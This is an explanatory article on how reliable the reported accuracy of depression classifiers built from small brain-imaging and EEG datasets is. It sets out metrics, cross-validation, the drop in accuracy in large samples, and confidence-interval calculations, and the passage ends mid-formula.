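# How reliable are the accuracy figures of deep-learning depression classifiers trained on small neuroimaging datasets?

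## What a depression classifier is and how its accuracy is measured

Major depressive disorder (MDD) is a psychiatric illness marked by persistent low mood and loss of interest. The World Health Organization counts more than 280 million people with depression, according to *Potential Clinical Applicability of Deep Learning* (2026), a review of 35 studies that applied neural networks to functional brain scans. Doctors have no blood test or scan that settles the diagnosis and rely mainly on a clinical interview. A depression classifier is a computer program that predicts this diagnosis from a physical measurement, usually a brain scan or a recording of brain activity. Researchers train it on data from patients and healthy controls whose diagnoses they already know, then test it on other people. Many studies with fewer than 100 participants report that such a program classifies 80 to 99 percent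 of people correctly, but tests on thousands of people have mostly produced far lower figures.

### From a recording to a predicted class

Yang, Dong and Zong (2025), in *Frequency Feature Fusion Graph Network For Depression Diagnosis Via fNIRS*, studied volunteers tested at the Renmin Hospital of Wuhan University. A device shone near-infrared light into the front of each participant's head at 53 measuring points, or channels. Blood absorbs this light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so this method, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), can track changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Facing a screen, each participant counted repeatedly from 1 to 16 for 30 seconds, named as many words as possible beginning with a given character for 60 seconds, then counted again for 60 seconds. At 20 readings a second, this produced 3,000 readings per channel at each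 of two wavelengths.

Software then removes the effects of head movement, heartbeat and slow drift, and converts the readings into concentrations of oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor haemoglobin. The researchers use the cleaned signals to calculate features, which are numbers that each summarise one aspect of the recording. Yang and colleagues take six statistics for every channel in every period, including the average, spread and extremes. They also break each signal into waves of different frequencies and keep the strongest few. With eight waves per signal, this produces more than 10,000 numbers per participant. Two further measures, correlation and coherence, describe how closely each pair of channels rises and falls together.

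The features go into a graph neural network, which treats the 53 channels as nodes and the correlations between them as links. In each layer, every node combines its own numbers with those of the nodes it is linked to, and stronger links count for more. The last layer produces probabilities for "depressed" and "not depressed" that add up to one, and the class with the larger probability is the prediction. During training, an algorithm goes through the training participants many times, compares these probabilities with each participant's known diagnosis, and adjusts the network's weights (parameters) to reduce the error.

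The diagnosis, or label, comes from outside the recording. In most brain-imaging studies, a clinician interviews the participant and applies the criteria of a diagnostic manual such as the DSM-5, which requires at least five symptoms over two weeks. The severity is then graded on a scale such as the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. Other datasets use a questionnaire instead of an interview. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (Macky Aleagha, Zohari and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) describes a widely used collection of 189 recorded conversations in which a score of 10 or more on the eight-question PHQ-8 counts as depression. Both kinds of label have weaknesses. *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (Song, Huo and colleagues, 2025) notes that clinicians differ in expertise and that patients may exaggerate or play down their symptoms. The network is trained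 to reproduce these labels and then scored against them, so mistakes in the labels affect both steps.

### Other recordings and typical designs

fNIRS reaches less deep into the brain and gives a coarser picture than functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen through the whole brain, usually while the participant lies still without a task. The standard processing route for fMRI discards the first few images, corrects for head movement, fits the brain to a common template and divides it into regions with an atlas, a ready-made map of the brain. Researchers then calculate the correlation between the signals of every pair of regions. An atlas of 116 regions gives 6,670 pairs, and an atlas of 200 regions gives 19,900. Of the 35 studies in *Potential Clinical Applicability of Deep Learning*, 30 used such correlations and 21 used a graph neural network.

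Structural MRI records anatomy and has no time dimension. *3DViT-GAT* (Alotaibi, Alhothali and Ali, 2025) used grey-matter images from a large Chinese consortium and cut out a cube around each atlas region. One network condensed each cube to 128 numbers, and a second network classified the resulting graph of regions.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Deviation Modeling for EEG-based Depression Detection*, used public recordings from 34 patients and 30 healthy controls. They trained two networks on the controls alone and gave the classifier a measure of how far each recording departed from the healthy pattern. A smaller EEG study, described in the survey by Macky Aleagha and colleagues, built its graph from the correlations between electrodes in 27 patients and 28 controls.

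### Few people, many numbers

Jiang and colleagues cut each EEG recording into overlapping five-second windows and, for one of their two classifiers, calculate 456 features from each window. This gives 13,953 windows from only 64 participants, and windows from the same person resemble one another far more than windows from different people do. *MODMA dataset* (2020) describes another open collection, which contains full 128-electrode EEG from 53 people.

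Each of 64 participants can be represented as a point in space, with one coordinate for each feature. With 63 or more features, a flat boundary can separate any group of these participants from the rest, unless the points happen to be specially aligned. This is true even if the labels are assigned by coin toss. A perfect score on the training participants is therefore no evidence that the features are related to depression.

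Neural networks add flexibility through their many weights. In the design by Alotaibi and colleagues, the first layer turns the 32,768 values in each 32 × 32 × 32 cube into 128, which takes about 4.2 million weights. Their study is one of the large ones, with well over 2,000 training participants in each round, but that layer still has nearly 2,000 weights per participant. If it were trained on 60 people, it would have about 70,000 per person.

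A network overfits when it fits accidental details of its training participants and then does worse on everyone else. Researchers try to limit this with dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, and with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. They can tell whether these measures worked only by testing the network on people outside the training data.

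### Counting the errors

Testing a classifier on people with known labels gives four counts, which form the confusion matrix. True positives (TP) are patients the classifier labels as patients, and false negatives (FN) are patients it labels as controls. True negatives (TN) are controls it labels as controls, and false positives (FP) are controls it labels as patients. Every common score except the area under the curve, explained below, is calculated directly from these four counts.

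Two models that Alotaibi and colleagues tested before adding the graph network show how the scores differ. One divides the brain with an anatomical atlas (AAL), the other with a functional atlas (Dosenbach). For each model, they report the one test group, out of ten, on which it was most accurate. The percentages exactly match whole-number counts for 128 patients and 110 controls, about a tenth of the 1,276 patients and 1,104 controls in their table of participants. Their text also gives a total of 1,586, which the percentages do not fit. The last column adds a trivial rule that labels everybody a patient.

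| | Formula | AAL model | Dosenbach model | Everybody "depressed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | TP | 119 | 101 | 128 |
| False negatives | FN | 9 | 27 | 0 |
| False positives | FP | 44 | 23 | 110 |
| True negatives | TN | 66 | 87 | 0 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 77.7% | 79.0% | 53.8% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 93.0% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 60.0% | 79.1% | 0% |
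| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 73.0% | 81.5% | 53.8% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 81.8% | 80.2% | 69.9% |

The two models differ by only about one percentage point in accuracy, but the AAL model correctly identifies 18 more patients and wrongly labels 21 more controls as depressed. Recall is the share of patients correctly identified, specificity is the share of controls correctly identified, and precision is the share of "depressed" labels that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. It doesn't count true negatives, which is why the trivial rule reaches almost 70 percent and why the AAL model has the higher F1 despite its lower accuracy. F1 also depends on which group counts as positive. If healthy people were the positive group, the AAL model's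 same 238 predictions would give an F1 of 71.4 percent.

Plain accuracy has a similar weakness when the groups differ in size. Yang and colleagues had 351 patients and 735 controls, so a program that labeled everyone healthy would be right 67.7 percent of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as guessing.

All these scores assume a cut-off, usually a probability of 0.5, above which the classifier labels a person depressed. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen control, so 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect ranking. Jiang and colleagues applied a network trained on one EEG collection to another, then shifted and rescaled its outputs using recordings from a few healthy people in the new collection. This adjustment raised accuracy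 from 67.4 to 89.2 percent but the AUC only from 93.4 to 94.2 percent, because the network had already ranked most people correctly and the cut-off had been in the wrong place.

The accuracy of an EEG classifier also depends on whether researchers count short windows of the recording or people, and a doctor would want to know the accuracy per person. Jiang and colleagues score every five-second window separately and then score every person. One of their two classifiers gives each person the class that most of their windows received, with ties counted as depression. It classified 95.3 percent of windows and 96.7 percent of people correctly.

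### Training, validation and test data

A sound evaluation needs data from three separate groups of people. Researchers use the training data to set the network's weights, and the validation data to make choices such as when to stop training or which version of the network to keep. The test data play no part in building or choosing the model, so the score on them estimates how well the classifier would do on new people from the same source.

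A single test group drawn from 64 participants would be tiny, so most small studies use k-fold cross-validation instead. Researchers divide the participants into k groups, or folds, of roughly equal size, train on all but one, and test on the one left out. They repeat this until every participant has been tested exactly once. Jiang and colleagues split 64 people into ten folds, which gives six or seven participants for testing and 57 or 58 for training each time, and they keep all of a person's windows in the same fold. A stratified version keeps the ratio of patients to controls about equal across the folds. Papers usually report the average score over the folds and its standard deviation.

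Cross-validation trains k different networks, so the average accuracy describes the training procedure rather than a single network that a hospital could install. The basic scheme also sets aside no validation data. If researchers use the left-out folds both to make choices about the model and to measure its accuracy, those folds are no longer pure test data. Nested cross-validation avoids this by making every choice within the training data.

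### Hyperparameters, sweeps, ablations and the letter k

Training sets a network's weights, but people choose its hyperparameters beforehand, such as the number of layers, the size of each adjustment step, and the share of units that dropout switches off. Alotaibi and colleagues list 21 such settings for their two networks, not counting the choice among four atlases and the number of links in the graph. In a sweep, researchers try several values of one setting while keeping the others fixed. Yang and colleagues, for example, kept the strongest wave in each signal, then the strongest two, and so on up to ten, and compared the scores.

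An ablation measures how much one component contributes to a classifier's score. Researchers remove the component, retrain the classifier and see how far the score falls. Yang and colleagues did this with a module that gives more weight to certain frequencies, and Jiang and colleagues did it with their measures of departure from the healthy pattern. Some fMRI studies use "ablation" to mean removing a brain region from the input to learn which regions the classifier depends on.

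Researchers often write such settings as k or K, but the letter has several unrelated meanings. In cross-validation it is the number of folds. In a graph it is often the number of neighbours each node keeps, or the number of strongest connections left after researchers delete the weak ones. In k-means clustering it is the number of groups into which the algorithm sorts the data, and in a k-nearest-neighbours classifier it is the number of most similar training examples used to classify a new case. Yang and colleagues use it for the number of waves they keep, and they test with four folds. Jiang and colleagues use K for something close to the number of clusters, the size of a "codebook" of typical patterns to which their network matches each piece of signal, and elsewhere in the same paper for the number of random noise samples. Alotaibi and colleagues link each brain region to its K = 10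 most similar regions, use K again for the four parallel attention units in their graph network, and evaluate with 10-fold cross-validation.

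## Accuracy reported by small studies and by large ones

Samples of 50 to 100 people, like those in the EEG studies described above, are the norm in this field. The most complete count comes from *Neuroimaging and neurophysiologic biomarkers for diagnosis and prognosis of depressive disorders*, a review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs by Sowerby, Landsteiner and colleagues (2026). They searched two medical databases for English-language work published between January 2010 and September 2023, and found 201 studies that tested how well a brain measurement could diagnose depression. Of these, 122 had fewer than 100 participants, including healthy controls, and 11 had more than 1,000. They left out studies with fewer than 30 people, so the true share of very small studies is higher.

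| Participants | Structural MRI | fMRI | Other MRI | EEG | Other techniques | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–99 | 26 | 36 | 7 | 46 | 7 | 122 |
| 100–249 | 26 | 23 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 58 |
| 250–499 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| 500–999 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Over 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Not reported | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 64 | 78 | 10 | 55 | 11 | 218 |

A study that used two techniques appears in two columns, so the 201 studies produce 218 entries. The figures of 122 and 11 are sums of these entries and may therefore be slightly too high. Sowerby and colleagues also state that only nine of all 320 depression studies in their collection, including those on treatment, had more than 1,000 participants, so at most nine diagnostic studies were that large. The main result holds even if all 17 surplus entries belong to small studies, because 105 of the 201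 studies (52 percent) would still have fewer than 100 participants.

Large samples are scarcest for EEG, where 46 of 55 studies had fewer than 100 people and the largest had 400. Few studies are very large, and the largest in the "other techniques" column, with 4,541 people, compared patients who had depression, a cognitive disorder or both, so it gives no accuracy for telling depressed people from healthy ones.

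### The pooled accuracy of 82.5 percent

Sowerby and colleagues did not collect accuracy figures, but *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (Morgado, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that did. The meta-analysis combined the results of 176 studies with 60,926 participants, and its pooled accuracy for classifying major depressive disorder was 82.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 81.0 to 83.9). The studies used biological and neuropsychological markers, so the figure does not describe brain scans alone.

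The interval is narrow because the average includes so many studies. It reflects how precisely the meta-analysis estimates the mean of the published figures, but if those figures are too high, the mean is too high by about the same amount. Morgado warns that most of the diagnostic studies reviewed relied on internal validation, in which researchers test a classifier on people from the same sample that supplied the training data. The average of 346 participants per study is also a poor guide to the size of a typical study, since a few large samples can account for much of the total.

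### Results on larger samples

In the 2018 Predictive Analytics Competition, 49 teams tried to recognise depression in structural MRI data from 2,240 people, with accuracies of around 60 to 65 percent. In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on a balanced set of 1,868 people from the competition and measured 61 percent accuracy. They then drew small samples from the same data to see how much the accuracy would vary.

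Stolicyn, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Automated classification of depression from structural brain measures*, found lower accuracy in a large sample than in a small one. They first compared 30 people from a Scottish cohort, who were depressed at the time of the scan according to a clinical interview, with controls matched for age and sex. They tried three types of classifier on several sets of brain measurements, with and without tuning and feature selection. The best combination, a decision tree that used the surface areas of cortical regions, reached 75 percent accuracy. They then ran the same kind of analysis in UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers, where more than 700 people with scans had reported current depression. The best accuracy there was 53.7 percent. For people who had experienced depression at some point in their lives, the best results ranged from 52.7 to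 60.3 percent, depending on the definition.

The two cohorts differed in how depression was identified as well as in sample size. A trained interviewer diagnosed the 30 Scottish patients, while most of the UK Biobank cases were identified from people's own answers to questions. Self-reported labels contain more mistakes, and community volunteers who report low mood may be less ill than patients with a formal diagnosis. One could therefore argue that the small studies show what a classifier can do with carefully diagnosed patients, and that large studies fail because their labels are poor.

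*A systematic evaluation of machine learning-based biomarkers for major depressive disorder* (Winter, Blanke and colleagues, 2024) answers much of this objection. Its 856 patients and 945 healthy controls all came from one German project, which recruited in Marburg and Münster with the same protocol and matched scanner settings. Trained staff made each diagnosis using a structured clinical interview. The data for each participant included a genetic risk score, structural MRI, fMRI at rest and during a task with emotional faces, and diffusion imaging, which maps the brain's wiring.

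Winter and colleagues trained and tested about four million models, using six families of conventional algorithms with many combinations of settings. They used nested cross-validation with ten outer and ten inner folds, which left about 180 people for testing in each outer fold. Mean balanced accuracy ranged from 48.1 percent (standard deviation 3.6) to 62.0 percent (standard deviation 4.8). They found a similarly weak result for structural MRI in a second cohort of 1,198 people from Münster.

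An earlier preprint, from 2023, covers 2.4 million models and gives more detail. The best single model used resting-state connectivity, the correlations between brain regions in a scan taken at rest, and reached 61.5 percent. The 62.0 percent came from combining the votes of all the models built on another resting-state measure. That figure is the highest of many results, so if anything it slightly overstates the accuracy. Feeding all types of scan into one model gave between 50.1 and 57.2 percent, no better than the best type alone.

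Winter and colleagues also checked whether the mixture of patients explained the low accuracy. Many of their patients had recovered by the time of the scan, and the group's average score on the Hamilton scale was only 9.4, which is low for people with depression. The models misclassified patients with severe symptoms somewhat less often, although the correlation was weak (r = −0.20). When the researchers kept only the 599 patients with current symptoms, the best result did not exceed 61.7 percent. Separate models for men, women and people aged 24 to 28 did no better. These subgroup models had fewer people to learn from, as the researchers acknowledge, so they could have missed a modest advantage for severe cases.

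In this sample, two short questionnaires separated patients from controls far more accurately than any brain scan. Balanced accuracy was 70.5 percent for a score of childhood maltreatment and 70.6 percent for a score of current social support, compared with 58.4 percent for the genetic risk score. People who are or have been depressed may remember childhood or judge friendships more negatively, so the answers may partly measure the illness itself. The questionnaires are still a useful standard, because a scan has to add something to what a patient can report on paper in a few minutes.

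### Correcting for unreliable diagnoses

Structured interviews reduce errors in the labels but do not remove them. Two clinicians who assess the same patient independently often disagree about MDD, and published estimates of their agreement go as low as 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the labels are that unreliable, some of a classifier's correct predictions might be counted as errors because the diagnosis is wrong.

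Winter and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with a standard correction from the theory of psychological testing. It starts from the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predicted and recorded labels, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The correction divides the MCC by the square root of the reliability, ρ:

corrected MCC = MCC / √ρ

When a classifier labels about as many people depressed as there are patients, the MCC equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a balanced accuracy of 61.5 percent gives an MCC of 0.23. Dividing 0.23 by the square root of 0.28 gives about 0.43, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of roughly 72 percent. The study's own calculation gave 71.8 percent for the best connectivity model and 73.4 percent for the voting models.

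This allowance is generous because agreement of 0.28 is the low end of the 0.28 to 0.60 range cited in *Deep learning using electroencephalogram (EEG) data for diagnosing and predicting SSRI response* (Olbrich, Jaworska and colleagues, 2026), and a research project with structured interviews and screened controls probably does better. At 0.60, the corrected figure would be only about 65 percent. However, the correction only rescores finished predictions, so it cannot show how much better a model might become if it learned from accurate labels, as Winter and colleagues point out.

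The same formula applies to the small studies. Under its assumptions, a test that detected true depression perfectly would have an MCC of √ρ against the recorded diagnoses. With a reliability ρ of 0.28, that is a balanced accuracy of about 76 percent, and with 0.60 it is about 89 percent. So a classifier that agrees with the recorded diagnosis 95 percent of the time would have to agree with the clinician who made it far more closely than a second clinician would. This limit may apply less to small studies, because they often recruit clear-cut patients and very healthy controls, on whom clinicians rarely disagree. In that case, their accuracy applies to an easier task than the one a doctor faces.

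### The correlation between sample size and accuracy

Across published studies of depression, the correlation between sample size and accuracy is about r = −0.32. Larger studies tend to report lower accuracy, but sample size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. The correlation was not significant at the 5 percent level, and one of this strength needs about 38 studies to reach significance. Correlations of similar size were significant for schizophrenia and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). An earlier pooled analysis of depression classifiers found no evidence that sample size affected accuracy.

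On its own, this is weak evidence about depression, partly because of the sizes of the studies. Most depression studies have between 30 and 250 participants, and a trend that appears mainly between 100 and several thousand participants is hard to detect when hardly any studies are near the upper end of that range.

The same trend is clearer in schizophrenia research. *Detecting neuroimaging biomarkers for psychiatric disorders* uses data from an earlier meta-analysis to examine the highest accuracy achieved by studies of each size. The maximum was 90 percent or more in small studies, fell steadily above 50 people per group, and was below 70 percent in studies with more than 150 per group.

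Quaak, van de Mortel and colleagues (2021) reviewed 53 papers from 2013 to 2019 in *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data*. Across all the papers, accuracy tended to fall as samples grew, but the trend was not significant within any single disorder. The autism studies show how much accuracy can depend on which people researchers test. Most networks trained on the large international autism collection reached between 65 and 71 percent, despite very different designs. One network trained and tested on 110 people from a single American centre reached 86.4 percent, but a similar network trained on several centres and tested on that same one reached 67.2 percent.

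Accuracy can also be high in large samples. Quaak and colleagues list two schizophrenia networks, tested on 1,100 people from seven centres, that reached 83 and 85 percent. The brain components for both seem to have been selected using the whole sample, including the test participants, although Quaak and colleagues think this may have had minimal effect. If those results hold, the low figures for depression reflect a weaker signal in the scans as well as stricter testing.

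### Whether deep networks do better

Winter and colleagues used no deep learning, so their conventional algorithms may have missed patterns that a deep network would find. Morgado gives this argument some support, reporting that deep networks beat standard machine learning in 32 of 35 direct comparisons across psychiatric neuroimaging. However, such comparisons often use small samples, and they favour the newer method if its inventors put more effort into tuning it than the baseline.

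The early evidence on depression was thin, and the review by Quaak and colleagues contains only two neural networks for classifying it. One reached 73 percent accuracy on 25 patients and 25 controls, using resting-state fMRI. The other reached 92.3 percent on 19 patients and 20 controls, or 36 of 39 people, using task fMRI. On the same data, a rule-based classifier without a neural network reached 94.8 percent by classifying one more person correctly.

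Later, larger tests include *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* (Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2025), which used structural MRI from 2,772 patients and 4,240 controls at 31 sites, collected by the international ENIGMA consortium. In an earlier ENIGMA benchmark, conventional classifiers had performed near chance at centres left out of the training data. That benchmark used averages over large brain regions, so the new study used the thickness of the cortex, its curvature and the depth of its folds at points across its surface. The researchers flattened these maps into two-dimensional images and gave them to DenseNet, a deep network designed for images. They expected it to beat a support vector machine, a conventional classifier that separates the groups with a flat boundary.

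DenseNet reached a balanced accuracy of 51 percent and the support vector machine 53 percent when tested on sites not used in training. When the training and test groups both included people from every site, DenseNet reached 58 percent and the support vector machine 55 percent. Neither the finer measurements nor the deeper network produced a usable classifier.

*Applying machine-learning and deep-learning to predict depression from brain MRI* (Jiang, Brianceau and colleagues, 2026) used data from single voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan. It came from a different team than the EEG study of 64 people. The researchers took UK Biobank participants whose hospital records contained a diagnosis of depression and matched each with four controls of the same sex and similar age, ancestry, smoking history and body mass index. The training group had 987 patients and 3,934 controls, and a separate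 test group had 483 patients and 1,939 controls.

A linear model that added up small contributions from 415,836 grey-matter voxels reached an AUC of 0.57. ResNet3D, a deep network that takes the whole three-dimensional image, reached 0.53, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. The researchers then repeated the deep-learning analysis with four other divisions of the data, and the network's score was significantly related to depression in only one of them.

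Jiang, Brianceau and colleagues also estimated the highest accuracy any such predictor could reach. In their training data, differences in grey matter accounted for about 6.1 percent of the variation in who had depression, which would limit the AUC to about 0.64. The estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, and it applies only to grey-matter structure and to diagnoses taken from hospital records, sometimes years before or after the scan. Within those limits, it suggests that a better network would gain little, because most of the information is not in the images. A genetic score for depression reached an AUC of 0.65 in the same cohort, and adding the brain-based score raised this only to 0.66. The linear score was still significantly associated with depression (p = 0.00001), which shows that a real difference between groups can be nearly useless for classifying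 one person.

The researchers also tried the linear score on a clinical sample of 64 hospital patients and 32 controls. None of its associations with depression survived correction for multiple tests, which they attribute to the small sample. Many published classifiers report accuracies above 90 percent on samples of about this size.

EEG does not measure anatomy, so the structural results do not establish how well it can classify depression. The network built by Olbrich and colleagues is a useful comparison because its data came from several laboratories. They combined six collections from Germany, Canada and the Czech Republic, with 203 patients and 146 controls. The laboratories had used different equipment, so they kept only the ten electrodes common to all and converted every recording to 250 readings a second. They cut the recordings into two-second pieces and set aside 40 people, 20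 from each group, for testing. They counted a person as correctly classified if at least half of that person's pieces received the right label.

The network correctly classified an average of 27 of the 40 unseen people (67.5 percent) over five runs, and its best run reached 70 percent. A random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, reached 66.1 percent using 47 standard EEG measurements. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers tested the random forest by leaving out one person at a time, but they differ by less than one person in 40.

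Even 67.5 percent may be somewhat higher than the accuracy a new clinic would get. The test participants came from the same laboratories as the training participants, and the two Czech collections contained only patients, so a network could have classified those recordings correctly just by recognising them as Czech. Olbrich and colleagues regard their figure as realistic and attribute many of the very high accuracies in EEG research to small samples and to data leakage, in which information about the test participants reaches the model.

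Alotaibi and colleagues reported accuracies of 77.7 and 79.0 percent for structural scans, which seem unusually high for a large sample, but each figure comes from the best of ten test groups.

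## Why a small test group gives an unstable accuracy

Alotaibi and colleagues tested each network on groups of about 238 people. With a group that size, an accuracy near 78 percent can be off by about five percentage points in either direction because of who happened to be in the group, even if the researchers make no mistakes. With 50 people, the margin is about eleven points.

### The standard error and the confidence interval

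Suppose a classifier would correctly label a share p of all the people it could ever meet. Each test person then counts as 1 (correct) with probability p and 0 (wrong) with probability 1 − p. The variance of one such result is p(1 − p). If the n test people are independent of one another, the variances add up, so the number of correct labels has a variance of np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

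SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Nobody knows p, so researchers put the measured accuracy in its place. For a classifier that labels 40 of 50 people correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The simplest 95 percent confidence interval, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors to each side and runs from 0.69 to 0.91. It is unreliable for small groups and high accuracies, partly because it uses the standard error at the measured accuracy instead of the true one. The Wilson interval contains every value of p for which a result of 40 out of 50 would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at that p. With p̂ for the measured accuracy and z = 1.96, its limits are:

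(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a classifier labels 40 of 50 people correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 0.67 to 0.89, so it might be right about two people in three or about nine in ten. Olbrich and colleagues' EEG network labelled an average of 27 of 40 unseen people correctly, which gives an interval from 0.52 to 0.80.

The "95 percent" describes the method, not any single interval. If researchers kept drawing new test groups and calculating new intervals, about 95 percent of those intervals should contain the true value, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report such intervals when they submit AI-based medical devices for approval, but academic papers often leave them out. According to *False Promises in Medical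 Imaging AI?* (2025), more than half of the papers at MICCAI 2023, a large conference on medical image computing, gave no measure of uncertainty. Among the classification papers that gave one, only 12 percent reported a confidence interval.

Researchers can also turn the formula around to find how many people they need for a margin of d:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If a classifier is 80 percent accurate, it must be tested on 246 people for the 95 percent confidence interval to have a margin of 5 points, or on 62 people for a margin of 10 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people tested, so halving it takes four times as many people.

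### Why the real error is usually larger

The formula describes the best case, in which the test people are independent and a finished classifier does not change. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) compared its predictions with the actual errors of cross-validation. In a simulation, he cross-validated a classifier whose true accuracy was 75 percent, then tested it on 10,000 new cases. He also used real brain scans, setting aside half of the data to check the cross-validated accuracy. With 100 cases, the formula predicts that 90 percent of results will fall within 7 points of the true accuracy, but both tests showed a range of about 10 points in either direction. For ordinary conditions, he gives an error of 15 points with 30 people, 10 with 100, 6 with 300 and 3 with 1,000. Correlated observations or an unstable classifier can make the error larger.

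The same problem occurred outside simulations, in a public competition on diagnosing schizophrenia from MRI. The organisers scored every entry on two separate test groups, of 30 and 28 people, and the two scores for the same method often differed by as much as 15 points. Varoquaux collected 642 neuroimaging studies from several reviews, and their median sample was 89 people.

### The simulation with depression data

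Flint and colleagues measured the effect for depression, using their balanced set of 1,868 scans from the 2018 competition. They reduced each scan to 58,255 grey-matter values and used a linear support vector machine with default settings as their standard classifier. To simulate many small studies, they drew 1,000 random samples of every size from 4 to 150 people, always with equal numbers of patients and controls.

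In the first experiment, they evaluated each sample by leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on everyone except one person, tests on that person, and repeats this for the whole sample. The second and third experiments separated two things that cross-validation mixes together. In the second, they varied the number of training people and always tested on 300. In the third, they trained one classifier on 1,254 people and varied only the number of people they tested it on. Flint and colleagues give the full results in their supplement:

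| Experiment | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest | Samples at 70% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out on the whole sample | 20 | 56% | 15 points | 10–95% | 13% |
| | 50 | 59% | 9 points | 16–82% | 8% |
| | 100 | 60% | 6 points | 35–81% | 2% |
| Varying training size, 300 test people | 20 | 59% | 7 points | 32–69% | under 1% |
| | 50 | 62% | 5 points | 38–70% | under 1% |
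| | 100 | 64% | 3 points | 51–70% | under 1% |
| Varying test size, one classifier | 20 | 67% | 11 points | 35–95% | 30% |
| | 50 | 66% | 6 points | 48–88% | 22% |
| | 100 | 66% | 4 points | 51–79% | 13% |

With 20 people, the same method applied to the same kind of data reached 95 percent accuracy in one sample and 10 percent in another. The highest accuracy with 100 people is 75 percent in the paper's abstract but 81 percent in its results section and supplement. The leave-one-out accuracies vary more than the standard-error formula predicts. The standard error from that formula is about 11 points for 20 people and 5 for 100. Each small sample also produces a different classifier, which adds to the variation.

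The paper's main text states that a test group of 100 still has a 13 percent chance of scoring 70 percent or more, and compares this with an average accuracy of 61 percent. These figures are inconsistent, because with an average of 61 percent and a standard deviation of 4 points, only about 2 percent of groups would reach 70 percent. According to the supplement, the researchers drew all the test groups in this experiment from one pool of 300 people, on which the classifier averaged 66 percent. The 13 percent is therefore the chance that a classifier with 66 percent accuracy reaches 70 percent. For a true accuracy of 61 percent, the binomial formula gives a chance of about 4 percent with 100 test people and 28 percent with 20. The gap between 61 and 66 percent is within the expected error for a group of 300, which has a standard error of about 3 points.

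Flint and colleagues checked whether their choice of method caused the spread. They repeated the test-size experiment with 48 other pipelines, which combined three classifier types with 16 ways of condensing or selecting the brain measurements. The pattern was the same, apart from one pipeline that put everybody in the same class. They also replaced the classifier with a dummy that ignored the scans and randomly labelled people as patients at the rate patients appeared in the training data. In leave-one-out tests on 20 people, the dummy's accuracy ranged from 15 to 80 percent.

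The dummy averaged 47 percent in that test, slightly below the expected 50 percent. With ten patients and ten controls, leave-one-out testing makes the tested person's group the smaller one in the training data. Leaving out one patient, for example, leaves nine patients among 19 people, so the dummy guesses "patient" for that person with a probability of only 9/19, or 47 percent.

### Larger training sets or larger test sets

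In this simulation, training on more people improved the classifier but did little to make a small test reliable. Mean accuracy rose from 59 percent with 20 training people to 64 percent with 100, and very poor classifiers became rarer. With a test group of 20, accuracy still reached as high as 95 percent, even though the classifier had trained on 1,254 people. With a test group of 300, hardly any sample reached 70 percent, even when the classifier had trained on only 20 people.

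The finding about training size may not apply to deep networks. A linear classifier seems to learn a simple rule from the scans of a few dozen people, and Flint and colleagues expect more complex models to gain more from additional data. However, deep-learning entries trained on well over a thousand people did no better in the 2018 competition. The finding about test size holds for any model, as the dummy shows. Flint and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to discard a promising model because its training sample was small, and to share it so that others can test it on many people without exchanging scans.

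### Why cross-validation does not solve the problem

Even with cross-validation, a study of 50 people has only 50 test cases. The standard deviation across the folds can also mislead, because it looks like a measure of uncertainty. Dividing it by the square root of the number of folds to get a standard error wrongly treats the folds as independent experiments.

In ten-fold cross-validation on 50 people, each network trains on 45, and any two networks have 40 of those people in common. Each person is a test case for one network and a training case for the other nine, so an unusual patient who distorts the training affects nine networks at once. The errors in different folds are therefore correlated, and the spread between folds does not show how much the overall results might change with a different 50 people.

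Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can fully repair this. For n people in folds of m, the variance of the cross-validated error is:

σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n

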